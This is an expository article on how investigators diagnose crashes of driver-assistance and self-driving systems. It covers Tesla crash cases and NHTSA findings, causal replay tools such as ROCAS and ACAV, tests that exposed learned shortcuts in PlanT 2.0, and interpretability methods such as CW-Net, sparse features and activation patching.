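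The Journal argued more broadly that Tesla's heavy reliance on cameras puts the public at risk, and its experts noted that other driver-assistance systems also use radar and lidar. More sensors would probably help with overturned trailers, because lidar measures the distance to a surface even if the software doesn't recognise the object. But they would not prevent every such crash, since the Uber car in Tempe had lidar and the Fords had radar.

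### A foot on the accelerator

Investigators can most easily identify the driver as a cause when the car recorded how they used the pedals. At about 8:03 p.m. on 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 went straight through a T-junction in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a brick house, killing Marta Avila, 76, who was inside. The driver told police he had been using the self-driving software, according to Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

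Three days later, Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy wrote that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, that the car had reached 73 mph, and that the pedal was still down after the crash, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The NTSB's preliminary federal report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), supports the main part of his account. Data recovered from the car showed that the driver engaged Full Self-Driving and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent. The car was going more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed.

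The driver's statement and the car's data may both be accurate, because a driver can control the speed while the system remains engaged in some respects. But the crash can be explained without an error of perception. The road ended at the junction, where the car should have turned right. At 70 mph, even a hard turn, with a sideways acceleration of 7 metres per second squared, would need a radius of about 140 metres, far larger than that of a residential street corner. The car could not have made the turn at that speed even if the system had detected the junction and the house perfectly.

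Investigators can also check accelerator data independently using the event data recorder. But the driver's use of the pedal doesn't always explain every part of a failure. In Key Largo, it did not account for the missing collision warning.

The pedal data cannot show why the driver pressed the accelerator. He might have done it deliberately, or mistaken it for the brake. Court records described in Fox 26 Houston's *Records claim Katy Tesla crash suspect overrode 'self-driving' mode before fatal incident* include searches on his phone in May for phrases such as "tesla fsd too timid". These suggest that he thought the system drove too cautiously, but they are weak evidence of what he meant to do a month later. Police said he was not drunk, and Covering Katy News reported that, early in its investigation, the sheriff's office had found no evidence of a mechanical malfunction.

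Police arrested the driver for manslaughter on 1 July. He had not entered a plea by mid-July, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026). Avila's family has sued the driver and Tesla. The NTSB's preliminary report did not determine a probable cause, and the agency does not appear to have published further findings since. It could still conclude that the car should have limited its acceleration towards the end of a residential street. That would be a criticism of how Tesla designed the override, but it would not be evidence that the car had learned a shortcut.

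### Why official findings so often name the driver

When a driver-assistance system misses a hazard that an attentive person could have avoided, the driver has failed too, and the driver's failure is usually easier to prove. In San Antonio, the driver-monitoring module recorded where the man was looking five times a second, while the module meant to show what the car detected recorded nothing. Investigators can also get blood tests, phone records and interviews, but they have no comparable evidence of why a network missed a car unless someone examines or tests the network.

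NHTSA's Autopilot investigation, known as EA22-002, went further by treating the weakness of driver supervision as a defect in the product. The agency opened it in June 2022 and closed it in April 2024. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). They set aside 489 as inconclusive or outside the investigation's scope, and sorted the other 467 into three groups:

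- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had inadvertently switched off the automatic steering.
- In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions, such as on wet roads.

NHTSA concluded that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it but did too little to keep them attentive. The agency did not simply blame drivers, because it considered their misuse foreseeable and Tesla's controls insufficient to prevent it. In December 2023, Tesla recalled all its models equipped with any version of Autopilot, about two million cars, to strengthen the warnings and make it clearer which mode the car was in.

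The best argument for this approach is that a regulator can reduce the danger without knowing which heuristic failed. The 211 frontal crashes may have involved several shortcuts, some written rules and a few objects the network had never encountered. An attentive driver could have helped in all of them, and could also help with an undiscovered shortcut. NHTSA found the same pattern across every Tesla model and hardware version, so a common remedy made sense. Drivers will still need to watch the road after the next software update, which might make a diagnosis of one network out of date.

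But the approach leaves the network's error in place, and the remedy works only if drivers do become more attentive, which can be hard to ensure. In the Philadelphia crash, for example, the Ford's monitoring system rated the driver as attentive, with high confidence, throughout the five seconds before impact because her eyes were directed at the windshield. She was probably looking at a phone held in the same direction. Gaze is a useful cue to attention, but here it failed in much the same way as a learned shortcut does. NHTSA was unsure whether Tesla's remedy was adequate, and opened a new inquiry into it when it closed EA22-002.

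Like the Journal's categories of Tesla crashes, NHTSA's groups don't show why the software failed. A crash would count toward the 211 whether the network had misjudged tail lights or had never encountered an overturned trailer. Some of the crashes that investigators set aside for lack of data may also have involved shortcuts. EA22-002 is good evidence that Tesla supervised its drivers badly, but it neither supports nor rules out any theory of what Autopilot had learned.

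This gap will matter more if manufacturers remove the supervising driver, because better driver warnings will no longer be able to compensate for a learned shortcut. The Associated Press reported in July 2026 that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was preparing to turn hundreds of thousands of existing Teslas into fully automatic vehicles.

NHTSA can also investigate the system's own performance. According to the Associated Press, a separate inquiry into Full Self-Driving, covering 3.2 million vehicles, began after crashes in which the system failed to alert drivers to take over in fog and other poor visibility. To find the cause of those failures, investigators need to know what the cameras could detect and whether the software registered that their view was poor. They could not learn either from evidence that the drivers were inattentive.

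The table lists the evidence that best distinguishes the four explanations. Since a crash can have several causes, evidence for one explanation does not rule out the others.

| Explanation | Distinguishing evidence |
|---|---|
| Learned shortcut | The system fails on a familiar kind of object when a particular cue is misleading, and succeeds when engineers change only that cue |
| Written rule | The code or the engineers confirm the rule, the log shows a correct detection that the software did not act on, or behaviour changes abruptly at a set threshold |
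| Unfamiliar object | The training data contain few or no similar examples, and the system fails on such objects even when engineers vary the lighting and other cues |
| Driver | Pedal or steering data show that the driver overrode the system, or gaze and phone records show that the driver failed to supervise it |

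## How does replaying a crash with altered inputs test a suspected cause?

To find out which cue misled a car, engineers can run its software on the same scene again with only that cue changed.

In open-loop replay, investigators feed the recorded sensor data into the software and note its outputs, which do not affect the recording. If the software now brakes two seconds earlier than it did on the road, the next camera image still shows the view from the real car's position. Open-loop replay is therefore useful for testing perception, such as how far away the network placed a motorcycle in a given frame, but it can't directly show whether the car would have stopped in time. In closed-loop replay, a simulator calculates where each command would have taken the car and generates what its sensors would have detected there. This can show whether the collision still happens, but only if the simulator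 imitates the sensors, brakes and other road users well enough. Even companies with their own cars rely heavily on simulation, which *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) attributes to the cost, danger and logistical difficulty of debugging real vehicles.

Before changing any inputs, engineers should replay the original scene and check that the software gives roughly the outputs in the log. They also need to know how much those outputs vary when nothing relevant has changed. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, measured this variation for PlanT 2.0, a research model that plans a car's path and speed. Listing the same surrounding objects in a different order altered its plans, though in 99 percent of cases by no more than 2 metres per second in speed and 1.5 metres in path. They then removed objects one at a time from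 more than 80,000 simulated scenes, and counted an object as influential only if its removal changed the plan by more than that. Without such a threshold, engineers replaying a crash could easily mistake random variation for the effect of a cue.

### When removing a cause changes nothing

The usual test of a cause is the but-for test: A caused B if both happened, and B would not have happened without A. It fails when two causes are each sufficient. Suppose a car does not brake for a stopped lorry because its network has misjudged the distance (S), but a written rule (R) would have kept it from braking for stationary objects anyway. The car crashes (C) if either is present:

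C = S or R.

The car still crashes if engineers correct only the distance, because the rule prevents braking, or if they delete only the rule, because the network misjudges the distance. Under the but-for test, then, neither the misjudged distance nor the rule was a cause. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example of two arsonists who drop lit matches in a forest when one match would have been enough to start the fire.

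Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a more exact notion, actual causality, to handle such cases. In the version that Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, use, a set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- The facts and the outcome both occurred.
- Changing those facts, and nothing else, would have changed the outcome.
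- No smaller part of the set would have been enough.

Neither the misjudged distance nor the rule meets the second condition alone, but together they do. The pair is therefore an actual cause, and each member counts as a cause because it is part of one. Each member's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the number of facts in the smallest actual cause that includes it. Here that is 1/2, whereas a fact that passes the but-for test has a responsibility of 1.

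An investigator who changes a suspected cue and gets the same crash can't rule out the cue yet. They also have to change it together with other candidates, which soon takes many replays, because ten candidates can be combined in 1,023 ways.

A related problem arises when one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle without her throw, so her throw fails the but-for test too. The full theory solves this by holding fixed the intermediate fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. For a crash, such facts have to come from the log. Suppose the tracking software dropped a motorcycle before a written speed rule that would also have led to the crash could take effect. Like Billy's rock, the rule did not cause the outcome, but an investigator who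 knew only the inputs and the final crash could not tell that.

### Narrowing the search from the recording

Some tools look for causes in the recording without re-running an altered scene. *ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) first divides the recording of a crash into frames of 0.08 seconds. For each frame, it records the car's surroundings, the nearby road users and the car's current plan. It splits the recording where these change, then discards segments in which most frames lack anything relevant, such as a junction or a nearby vehicle. In the paper's tests, this removed 62 percent of the frames recorded before the crash and kept 94 percent of the critical ones.

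The tool then examines frames where the car did something risky, such as deciding to overtake at a junction, and compares the car's predictions with what happened later in the recording. It first checks whether the software had classed the other vehicle as one to ignore, and then whether that vehicle took a path the software had not predicted. If neither explains the crash, it checks whether the decision to overtake or yield was unsafe, and whether the planned speed left too little room. Finally, it checks whether the car failed to follow its plan, for example because it skidded.

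Sun and colleagues tried this on 110 simulated crashes of Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, and found at least one causal event in 103 of them. They also inserted eight known faults into Apollo and collected 1,206 crashes. The tool was right in 96 percent of the crashes caused by prediction faults and 86 percent of those caused by planning faults.

These are good results for a tool that only reads recordings, but they also show why investigators need replay. The tool flagged the car as out of control in all 103 crashes, because they all happened in simulated rain or snow. Investigators would have to repeat the crashes on a dry road to tell which ones would not have happened without the skidding.

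ACAV would also be a poor test of the tail-light hypothesis. It has no category for perception errors, and it reconstructs the other vehicles' true paths from later parts of the same recording. If a car had logged a motorcycle at five times its real distance throughout, the reconstructed path would contain the same error.

In *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), Zheng, Li and colleagues use language models to suggest which module failed and check each suggestion against the recording. They then compare the module's documentation with its code to find the faulty function. They tested this on 72 Apollo faults: 63 they had inserted themselves and nine real bugs from Apollo's history. They kept a fault only if the car failed with it and passed without it in the same scene, which is a counterfactual test. Their tool named the right module more often than ACAV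 did, and its first five guesses included the right part of the code for seven of the nine real bugs. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), which deals with heavy vehicles, likewise works from the recording of an incident without reconstructing the scene.

This saves a lot of work, but these tools look for faults in code that engineers wrote. Comparing code with documentation will not reveal a learned heuristic, because it is in the network's weights.

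### Changing the scene, then the settings

*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) re-runs the crash. One case involves LAV, an open-source driving system that won a simulator competition in 2021. LAV stopped abruptly in a roundabout, where another vehicle could have hit it from behind.

ROCAS first reconstructs the event in a simulator from the logged positions of the car and other vehicles. It then keeps the software unchanged and searches for the smallest change to the surroundings that prevents the failure. In the roundabout, removing a red truck ahead of the car was enough. ROCAS then compares the messages between modules in the runs with and without the failure to find the module that diverged first.

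Finally, ROCAS restores the original scene and changes only that module's settings. LAV braked whenever a network estimated the probability that it should brake at above 0.1, and with the truck in view that estimate was around 0.2. When the researchers raised the threshold to 0.5, the car drove on. Raising its maximum speed instead made no difference. ROCAS also requires the car to behave much as it originally did until shortly before the failure, because otherwise ROCAS could prevent any crash by keeping the car parked.

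The researchers tested ROCAS on 144 simulated collisions and emergency stops, which they sorted into 12 types. It found a responsible setting for ten of the types. The other two types, which included seven cases in total, mostly involved abilities the software lacked, such as avoiding a vehicle about to hit the car from the side. Comparing the messages was essential because Apollo has 1,114 settings, and searching all of them found nothing in 12 hours.

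ROCAS works best when the cause is a written rule. Apollo treated any obstacle moving slower than 0.99 metres per second as stationary, and in one type of crash the other car was moving at 0.98. The collision did not happen if the car went at 1.2 metres per second or if the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.5, and both results point to the threshold as the cause.

Removing the red truck shows that the truck mattered, but not that its colour did, so the diagnosis doesn't identify the shortcut. The researchers think the truck resembled a red traffic light to the network. This is plausible, but to test it they would have to repaint the truck and leave it where it was. ROCAS can change a vehicle's colour, so the test would have been easy to add.

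Raising the threshold also leaves the network's mistake in place and may create a new danger. In another case, LAV stopped for a traffic light that did not apply to it, and ROCAS had to raise the threshold to 0.9 to prevent the stop. A car with that setting might drive through any red light that the network was less than 90 percent sure about. The researchers tested the new settings on 200 slightly altered versions of the original scenes, and the cars completed their trips more often than before. However, the car had braked unnecessarily in the original scenes, so altered versions of them are a poor test of whether it will now fail to brake when it should.

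ROCAS relies on the boundaries between modules, so with an end-to-end system it can identify the object that triggered a failure but not what went wrong inside the software.

### The smallest set of objects that reproduces a crash

A group led by Khen Elimelech at King's College London has applied actual causality to simulated crashes without needing access to the software's internals. In their experiments, a neural network steers a car along a track with round obstacles and hits one. The researchers then look for the smallest set of obstacles that is enough to produce the same crash. They clear the track, put different combinations of obstacles back in their original places, and run the car again each time.

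Two rules keep the explanations sensible. An explanation may include only obstacles that the car's sensors detected before the crash, which excludes those farther along the track. The car must also crash in the same way in the replay, which in these experiments meant hitting the same obstacle. In one example, the car still crashes after an obstacle is removed, but somewhere else, so the remaining obstacles do not explain the original crash.

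The group tested 32 crashes on tracks with 6 to 15 obstacles, and typically two or three obstacles were enough to reproduce the crash. With 15 obstacles, trying every combination took a median of 1,152 runs. A faster method used 200 runs with random obstacles removed to estimate each obstacle's responsibility, then tried the most responsible ones first. It needed a median of 399 runs in total and found equally small sets. On tracks with six obstacles, trying every combination took 64 runs, fewer than the 200 needed for the estimates alone.

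Removing an object is a drastic change, and the follow-up by Yaacov and colleagues shows why this is a problem. In one crash, removing any one of five obstacles would have prevented the collision, so all five had a responsibility of 1, although three of them were enough to reproduce it. The researchers therefore moved obstacles instead of removing them, and redefined responsibility as

1 / (1 + d),

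where d is the size of the smallest change involving that obstacle that averts the crash. The five obstacles now scored between 0.36 and 0.90, and the three that reproduced the crash came out on top. A score of 0.90 corresponds to a d of about 0.11, and a score of 0.36 to about 1.8, so the crash was roughly 16 times as sensitive to the first obstacle as to the last. In 1,500 crashes across two simulators, this ranking generally led to an explanation in fewer runs than the old one.

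*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a method that starts with a crash and looks for a similar scene in which the system succeeds. This is closer to the question an investigator usually has. The evaluation covers how often the method finds such a scene, how closely the scene resembles the original, and how long the search takes.

All of this work explains crashes in terms of objects, but a shortcut depends on some property of an object. Applied to the Utah crash, the King's College method would most likely identify the motorcycle, whose involvement nobody disputes. Testing the tail-light hypothesis would require varying cues such as the spacing, height and brightness of the lamps. The newer definitions allow this because they work for any continuous input, but the experiments so far have varied only the positions of obstacles.

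### How altered scenes exposed shortcuts in PlanT 2.0

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) varied individual cues to test their driving planner, PlanT 2.0. They trained it on about 500,000 examples from a simulator to imitate a rule-based driving program. The planner receives a list of the objects around the car, with their types and positions, instead of camera images, so the researchers could move a traffic cone by editing a number. It performed very well by the usual measures. On a standard set of 220 short routes, it scored 92.4, slightly more than the best earlier learned planner, while the program it imitated scored 97.

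The planner could steer around a construction site in its lane. But when the researchers moved the site into the opposite lane or off to the right, it swerved as if the site were still in front of it. When they removed the cones and left only the warning sign blocking the lane, it planned to drive straight into the sign. It had learned to make the same manoeuvre whenever there were cones.

The planner had also learned to use the car's own angle as a sign that the road was clear. The program it imitated only began to pull out around an obstacle when nothing was coming, so in the training data a car turned towards the other lane could safely keep going. The researchers placed the car behind an obstacle with traffic approaching and rotated it a little at a time. In all four kinds of scene they tested, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed at around 10 to 15 degrees. Since they changed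 only the angle, this is strong evidence that the planner used it.

Another failure is harder to classify. The planner correctly slowed down more when the researchers placed its car closer to a parked vehicle that was about to pull out. But at distances below 6 metres, it planned to continue at 36 kilometres per hour, which would have caused a collision. The training data contained no examples of a vehicle pulling out so late, so the planner may simply not have learned how to respond.

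Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to a lack of variety in the training data. This explanation fits their results well, particularly for the car's angle, but they left it to later research to test this by retraining the planner on more varied data. They also point out that their planner receives perfect information about its surroundings. A system that uses cameras can also misperceive its surroundings, and changing one cue in an image is much harder than changing one number in a list.

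Checking which objects a network gives the most weight can be a poor substitute for altering its inputs. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez compared PlanT 2.0's attention weights, which control how much information passes from each object to the plan, with the effect of removing the object. On straight single-lane roads, when the weights singled out one object, removing it made a real difference only 28 percent of the time. The removal test can also miss causes, because it removes objects one at a time. If two stopped cars both block the lane, removing either one may change nothing, so the test would count neither as a cause.

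### A replay that would test the tail-light hypothesis

Apparently no one has published such a replay for either of the July 2022 motorcycle crashes. For the Utah crash, engineers would need the camera recording, the log and the software version that was driving. They would first confirm that an unaltered replay matches the log. Then they would move the motorcycle's two lamps closer together or farther apart in every frame, keeping the motorcycle's true distance and speed the same. For each altered recording, they would note the software's estimates of distance and speed, its label for the motorcycle, and when it requested braking.

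If the network calculates distance as if all tail lights were a car's width apart (taken here as 1.5 metres), its estimate should be inversely proportional to the actual spacing of the lamps. The table shows the predicted estimates for a motorcycle 30 metres away. The third column is for a network that gives equal weight to lamp spacing and an accurate cue, by taking the geometric mean of the two distances.

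| Lamp spacing | Estimate from spacing alone | Estimate from spacing and an accurate cue | Estimate if spacing has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 metres | 225 metres | 82 metres | 30 metres |
| 0.3 metres | 150 metres | 67 metres | 30 metres |
| 0.5 metres | 90 metres | 52 metres | 30 metres |
| 1.0 metre | 45 metres | 37 metres | 30 metres |
| 1.5 metres | 30 metres | 30 metres | 30 metres |

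A motorcycle with lamps 1.5 metres apart would look very odd, and the network might respond to the oddness rather than to the spacing. Engineers should therefore also try small changes. If the network relies on spacing alone, moving the lamps from 0.30 to 0.33 metres apart should shorten its distance estimate from 150 to about 136 metres.

Several controls would help rule out other explanations:

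- Erase the lamps and redraw them in the same place. If the estimate changes, the editing itself is affecting the network.
- Brighten or dim the lamps without moving them, in case the network takes dim lamps for distant ones.
- Raise or lower both lamps together, since their height in the image is also a cue to distance.
- Replace the two lamps with a single one of the same total brightness. If the estimate is just as wrong, spacing is probably not the explanation.
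- Move something irrelevant, such as a roadside reflector, by the same number of pixels.

Investigators could also move an ordinary car's lamps to 0.3 metres apart. If the software then places the car five times too far away, the shortcut applies to vehicles in general, not only to motorcycles.

These tests can all be open-loop, but they show only whether spacing affects the estimated distance. A car with a wrong estimate might still brake in time, so engineers would have to repeat the main test in closed loop, where the simulated car slows down when the software brakes.

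The results would strongly support the hypothesis if the estimates roughly followed the second column, the controls had little effect, and the car braked early enough to avoid the motorcycle or hit it much more slowly when the lamps ahead were set wider apart. If the estimate stayed near 30 metres whatever the spacing, the hypothesis would be wrong for this crash. If dimming the lamps changed the estimate but moving them did not, the network would be using a different shortcut.

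The result would be hardest to interpret if the estimate clearly depended on the spacing of the lamps, but the crash still happened when the lamps were moved. Perhaps the rider slowed down so close to the Tesla that even a correct estimate would not have helped. Or perhaps a second fault was also enough to cause the crash, such as a tracking rule that discarded the motorcycle as implausible. To find out, engineers could disable the rule, with and without moving the lamps. If the crash disappears only when they do both, the shortcut and the rule are each part of an actual cause. If disabling the rule is enough, the third condition rules out the shortcut, unless moving the lamps prevents the crash in some other combination.

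### Why a clean result can still mislead

Engineers need the exact software version from the crash, because an update can change what a network has learned. They also need the calibration of that car's cameras and a recording that starts early enough for the tracking software to build the same history. Feng and colleagues used the last 30 seconds before each accident.

Altered images can affect a network differently from real ones. To move a lamp in a night-time image, engineers must also move its glow on the road and the glare in the lens, and a network may respond to small errors that a person would miss. They can check for this by rendering the unaltered scene and comparing the network's outputs with those in the log, although a good match does not guarantee that the altered scenes are realistic enough. Engineers could avoid the problem with a physical test, in which they drive a car with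 the 2022 software at night towards a dummy motorcycle with a realistic rider and lamps on an adjustable bar.

Experience with real crashes is also lacking. The ACAV, ROCAS and King's College studies all used simulated ones. Feng and colleagues explain that companies generally treat data from real accidents as proprietary and that real-world experiments are often too expensive.

Even a perfect replay will usually turn up many ways to avert the same crash. In one ROCAS case, Apollo stopped behind two stationary vehicles although there was room to pass between them. Either moving one vehicle by 5 centimetres or reducing a setting for sideways clearance from 0.6 to 0.2 solved the problem. In Utah, a slower Tesla, a more alert driver or a rider who stayed in his lane might each have prevented the collision, whether or not the software misread the tail lights.

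Measuring the size of each change helps only if the changes are comparable. Yaacov and colleagues let the user choose how to measure distance, which is easy enough when every change moves an obstacle. But there is no natural way to compare a 20-centimetre change in lamp spacing with a 5 mph change in speed. Investigators should therefore decide which changes to test, and how large to make them, before they run the replay. Otherwise they can keep trying changes until one supports the theory they already had.

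## What can interpretability tools show inside the network?

Replaying a crash with the tail lights moved apart can show that a network's distance estimate depends on their spacing, but someone has to suspect the lights first. Investigators can use interpretability tools to examine the calculations that turn the camera image into a braking decision. The tools might reveal a cue that nobody had thought of, or show which part of the network passed on the error. This requires access to the network itself, or at least a recording of its internal activity.

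A network turns each image into a series of lists of numbers, one per layer. These numbers, called activations, change with every frame, while the weights stay the same until the next update. Attribution maps, concept explanations and sparse features all describe what happens in the network when it makes a decision. Only interventions give direct evidence of what caused the decision, because they test whether changing the activations changes it.

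### Attribution maps

An attribution map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced an output, such as a braking command. The simplest kind measures how much the output f would change if a pixel xᵢ became slightly brighter. This is the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, which software can calculate for every pixel in one backward pass through the network.

Other methods instead divide the network's output among the neurons that produced it. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, use layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the network's score for a planned path in proportion to each neuron's contribution. If two neurons contributed 6 and 2 to a total of 8, they get three quarters and one quarter of the score. Repeating this layer by layer back to the image produces a heat map.

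If such a map for the Utah crash highlighted the motorcycle's tail lights, it would fit the tail-light hypothesis, but a network that relied on the lamps' brightness or height could produce much the same map. The map shows a location, while a shortcut usually depends on some property of what is there. Motzkus and Bernhard also warn that a network may respond to the weather or the layout of the whole scene, which a heat map cannot show well. In GTRS, one of the two driving networks they studied, the structure of the image layers could produce strong highlights in the centre of the picture, where the vehicle ahead would be on a straight road, and these highlights hid the real pattern.

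Attribution can be more useful for showing that a network does not use an input. In iPad, the other network, the researchers found no measurable gradient from the output to the rear-facing camera, and removing that camera's images left the internal features they were tracking unchanged. If investigators found the same in a crashed car's network, they could rule out headlights behind the car as the source of the software's error.

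### Concepts and the Motional test car

Concept explanations describe a network's activity in terms that people already use, such as "close to cyclist". A common method is to label many scenes by hand and train a small classifier to predict the labels from the network's activations. If the classifier succeeds, the network contains the information, but the planner may not use it, so the network could represent a cyclist accurately and still plan a path through them.

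Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the robotaxi company Motional developed CW-Net to close this gap. They insert a concept classifier into the middle of a trained planner, and the last part of the planner then uses the concepts to choose a path. According to MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, they trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled scenes and designed it to imitate the original planner's decisions. Momchil Tomov, a Motional engineer who worked on it, says its driving performance differs from the original planner's by less than 1 percent.

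The team tried CW-Net on a Motional vehicle with a safety driver. In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. CW-Net's display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that did not exist (Tomov, 2026, *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*).

The car also stopped reliably for a cyclist, so the safety driver reasonably assumed that the planner was taking the cyclist into account. CW-Net showed that the planner was not doing so and had chosen a path that would have hit the cyclist. The car stopped only because a separate emergency braking system activated when it got too close. The two accounts give slightly different reasons for the planner's choice. MIT AeroAstro says the model wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist, while Tomov says the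 car detected the cyclist properly but the planner did not base its decisions on that. These could both be true if a different part of the software detected the cyclist.

Investigators could mistake this for good driving if the log showed only a detected cyclist followed by a stop. A log that recorded which system requested the braking would also have revealed the emergency stop, without any interpretability tool. CW-Net added evidence that the cyclist had no influence on the planner's decision.

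In the cone example, removing the cone ruled out the obvious cause of the stop, and CW-Net supplied a better one, an imaginary stopped vehicle. Tomov attributes this mistake to the planner's training data. Neither explanation identifies what in the scene triggered the mistake, so the researchers still had not found the shortcut behind it.

CW-Net is also limited to the concepts its designers chose. If the Utah Tesla had used it, the display might have shown something like "following distant vehicle". That would have accurately described the planner's reason and been valuable evidence of a misjudged distance. But without a concept for lamp spacing, the display could not have shown that lamp spacing was the cue.

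If investigators fitted CW-Net after a crash, they would be studying a modified planner that imitates the original, and a small average difference in performance doesn't guarantee that the two behave alike in the rare scene that matters. The planner in these tests was an experimental version with known gaps, so its mistakes are weak evidence about Motional's current cars. The team also ran a larger online study using situations recorded in Las Vegas and found that the explanations helped people better predict what the car would do. This is a good measure of how well people understand a car's behaviour, but someone can predict a failure without knowing which cue caused it.

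### Sparse features

Researchers can also extract features from the activations without first deciding what to look for. Individual neurons are often hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, a small second network, rewrites the activations x as a combination of simpler patterns:

x ≈ Dz.

Each column of D is a feature, and each number in z is the strength of the corresponding feature in the current frame. Training keeps the difference between x and Dz small while forcing most of the numbers in z to be zero. Researchers then look at the images in which a feature is strongest and try to name it, for example "car ahead".

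The features rarely capture everything. The set that Motzkus and Bernhard chose for GTRS had 256 features, with 64 in use at a time, and reproduced 99.5 percent of the variation in the activations. But when they ran the network on the reconstructed activations, its overall driving score fell from 0.524 to about 0.497, on a scale where 1 is best. The missing half of a percent therefore contained something the planner used, and could in principle contain a shortcut.

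Sparse features can also show roughly which inputs a network responds to. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, studied a planner that receives one front-camera image, the car's recent motion and a route command (left, right or straight). They combined 9,000 images with different commands and motion histories and measured how much the features varied. The image alone accounted for 14.3 percent of the variation, and its interactions with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5 percent. The remaining 67 percent came from the route command and the car's motion.

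This fits the concern that end-to-end networks neglect the scene and rely on how the car is already moving. But the percentages depend on how widely the researchers varied each input. They also describe the features rather than the car's decisions, so a feature that rarely changes could still make the car brake.

### Changing the activity to test a cause

In an intervention, researchers run the network on a scene, change one feature, leave the others alone and let the rest of the calculation continue. They may set the feature to zero, amplify it, or replace its value zᵢ with its average over many scenes, z̄ᵢ. In the last case, known as activation patching, the size of the effect is

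|f(z) − f(z with zᵢ replaced by z̄ᵢ)|.

If the output barely changes, the network didn't need that feature's particular value in this scene. If the car now brakes, the value made a difference. This is the but-for test applied inside the network, and it fails in the same way when two features carry the same information.

Gagvani and colleagues show that skipping this step can be misleading. They used an image editor to turn green traffic lights red and to add stop signs or pedestrians, then recorded which features responded. Separately, they amplified those features and measured the effect on braking. If the features that respond to a red light also make the car brake, the two results should agree. The results had the same sign only 61 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent by chance. The correlation was 0.172, so the size of a feature's response accounted for only about 3 percent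 of the variation in its effect on braking.

The researchers emphasise that the relationship was positive but acknowledge that some of the responsive features do not clearly lead to braking. The weakness of the relationship matters more to an investigator, because a feature could become active whenever a motorcycle's lamps appear and still have almost no influence on whether the car brakes. Imperfect image edits may have weakened the correlation, and all the tests were open-loop.

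Interventions would be most informative in combination with an altered replay. For the Utah crash, engineers could run the original recording and a version with the lamps moved to a car's width apart, then copy one feature's activity from the altered run into the original. Suppose the network estimates 150 metres in the original run and 30 metres in the altered one, and copying the feature brings the original estimate down to 60. The feature then carries

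(150 − 60) / (150 − 30) = 0.75,

or three quarters of the effect. Copying an unrelated feature should change very little. This would show not only that lamp spacing matters but also where the network turns it into distance, and engineers could check whether the same feature misjudges other vehicles.

### Sixteen simulated crashes

In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt so far to prevent crashes by editing sparse features. They studied driving world models, which both predict how a scene will develop and choose the car's actions. Each of their features is a small group of related patterns, so it can vary in character as well as in strength.

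The researchers simulated the crashes. They searched recordings of real journeys for scenes in which a model's four-second plan would have hit another vehicle, although the human driver had not. They chose eight cases from each of two models, SimWAM and DriveLaW-Act, and ran them without letting the models revise their plans. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths without reacting. Some of these plans might not have led to a crash on the road, because a real car would have had several chances to correct them.

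For each case, the researchers shortlisted features associated with cars or road surfaces, then searched for an edit that avoided the collision. When an edit seemed to work, they repeated it twice with different random noise in the planning process. To pass all the driving checks, the car also had to stay on the road, go in the right direction, keep a safe time to collision, drive comfortably and make progress without backing up.

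| Result | SimWAM (8 cases) | DriveLaW-Act (8 cases) | Total (16 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault contact in the run used to choose the edit | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| All driving checks passed in that run | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| No at-fault contact in all three runs | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| All driving checks passed in all three runs | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The edits were therefore much better at preventing contact than at producing good driving. In four of the DriveLaW-Act cases, the edit prevented contact in all three runs, but each run still failed at least one driving check. Counting only the avoided collisions would have made the method look nearly twice as reliable as it was.

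Two of the SimWAM edits show why even a successful edit may not explain a crash. In the first, the car was about to hit a box truck, so the researchers added activity to a feature that normally responds to the rear ends of cars. The car slowed and stayed at least 1.25 metres from the truck. When they instead added random patterns within the same feature, the car still crashed in all three attempts. Tao and colleagues suggest that information about vehicles had too little influence on the original plan.

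But the researchers had fitted the successful pattern on a different scene to make the car slow down without moving sideways, so it is not surprising that it slowed the car here too. Pressing the brake pedal would also have prevented the collision without showing why the software had failed to brake. The edit worked even when they applied it away from the part of the image containing the truck, which makes it harder to interpret as correcting the network's response to the truck specifically.

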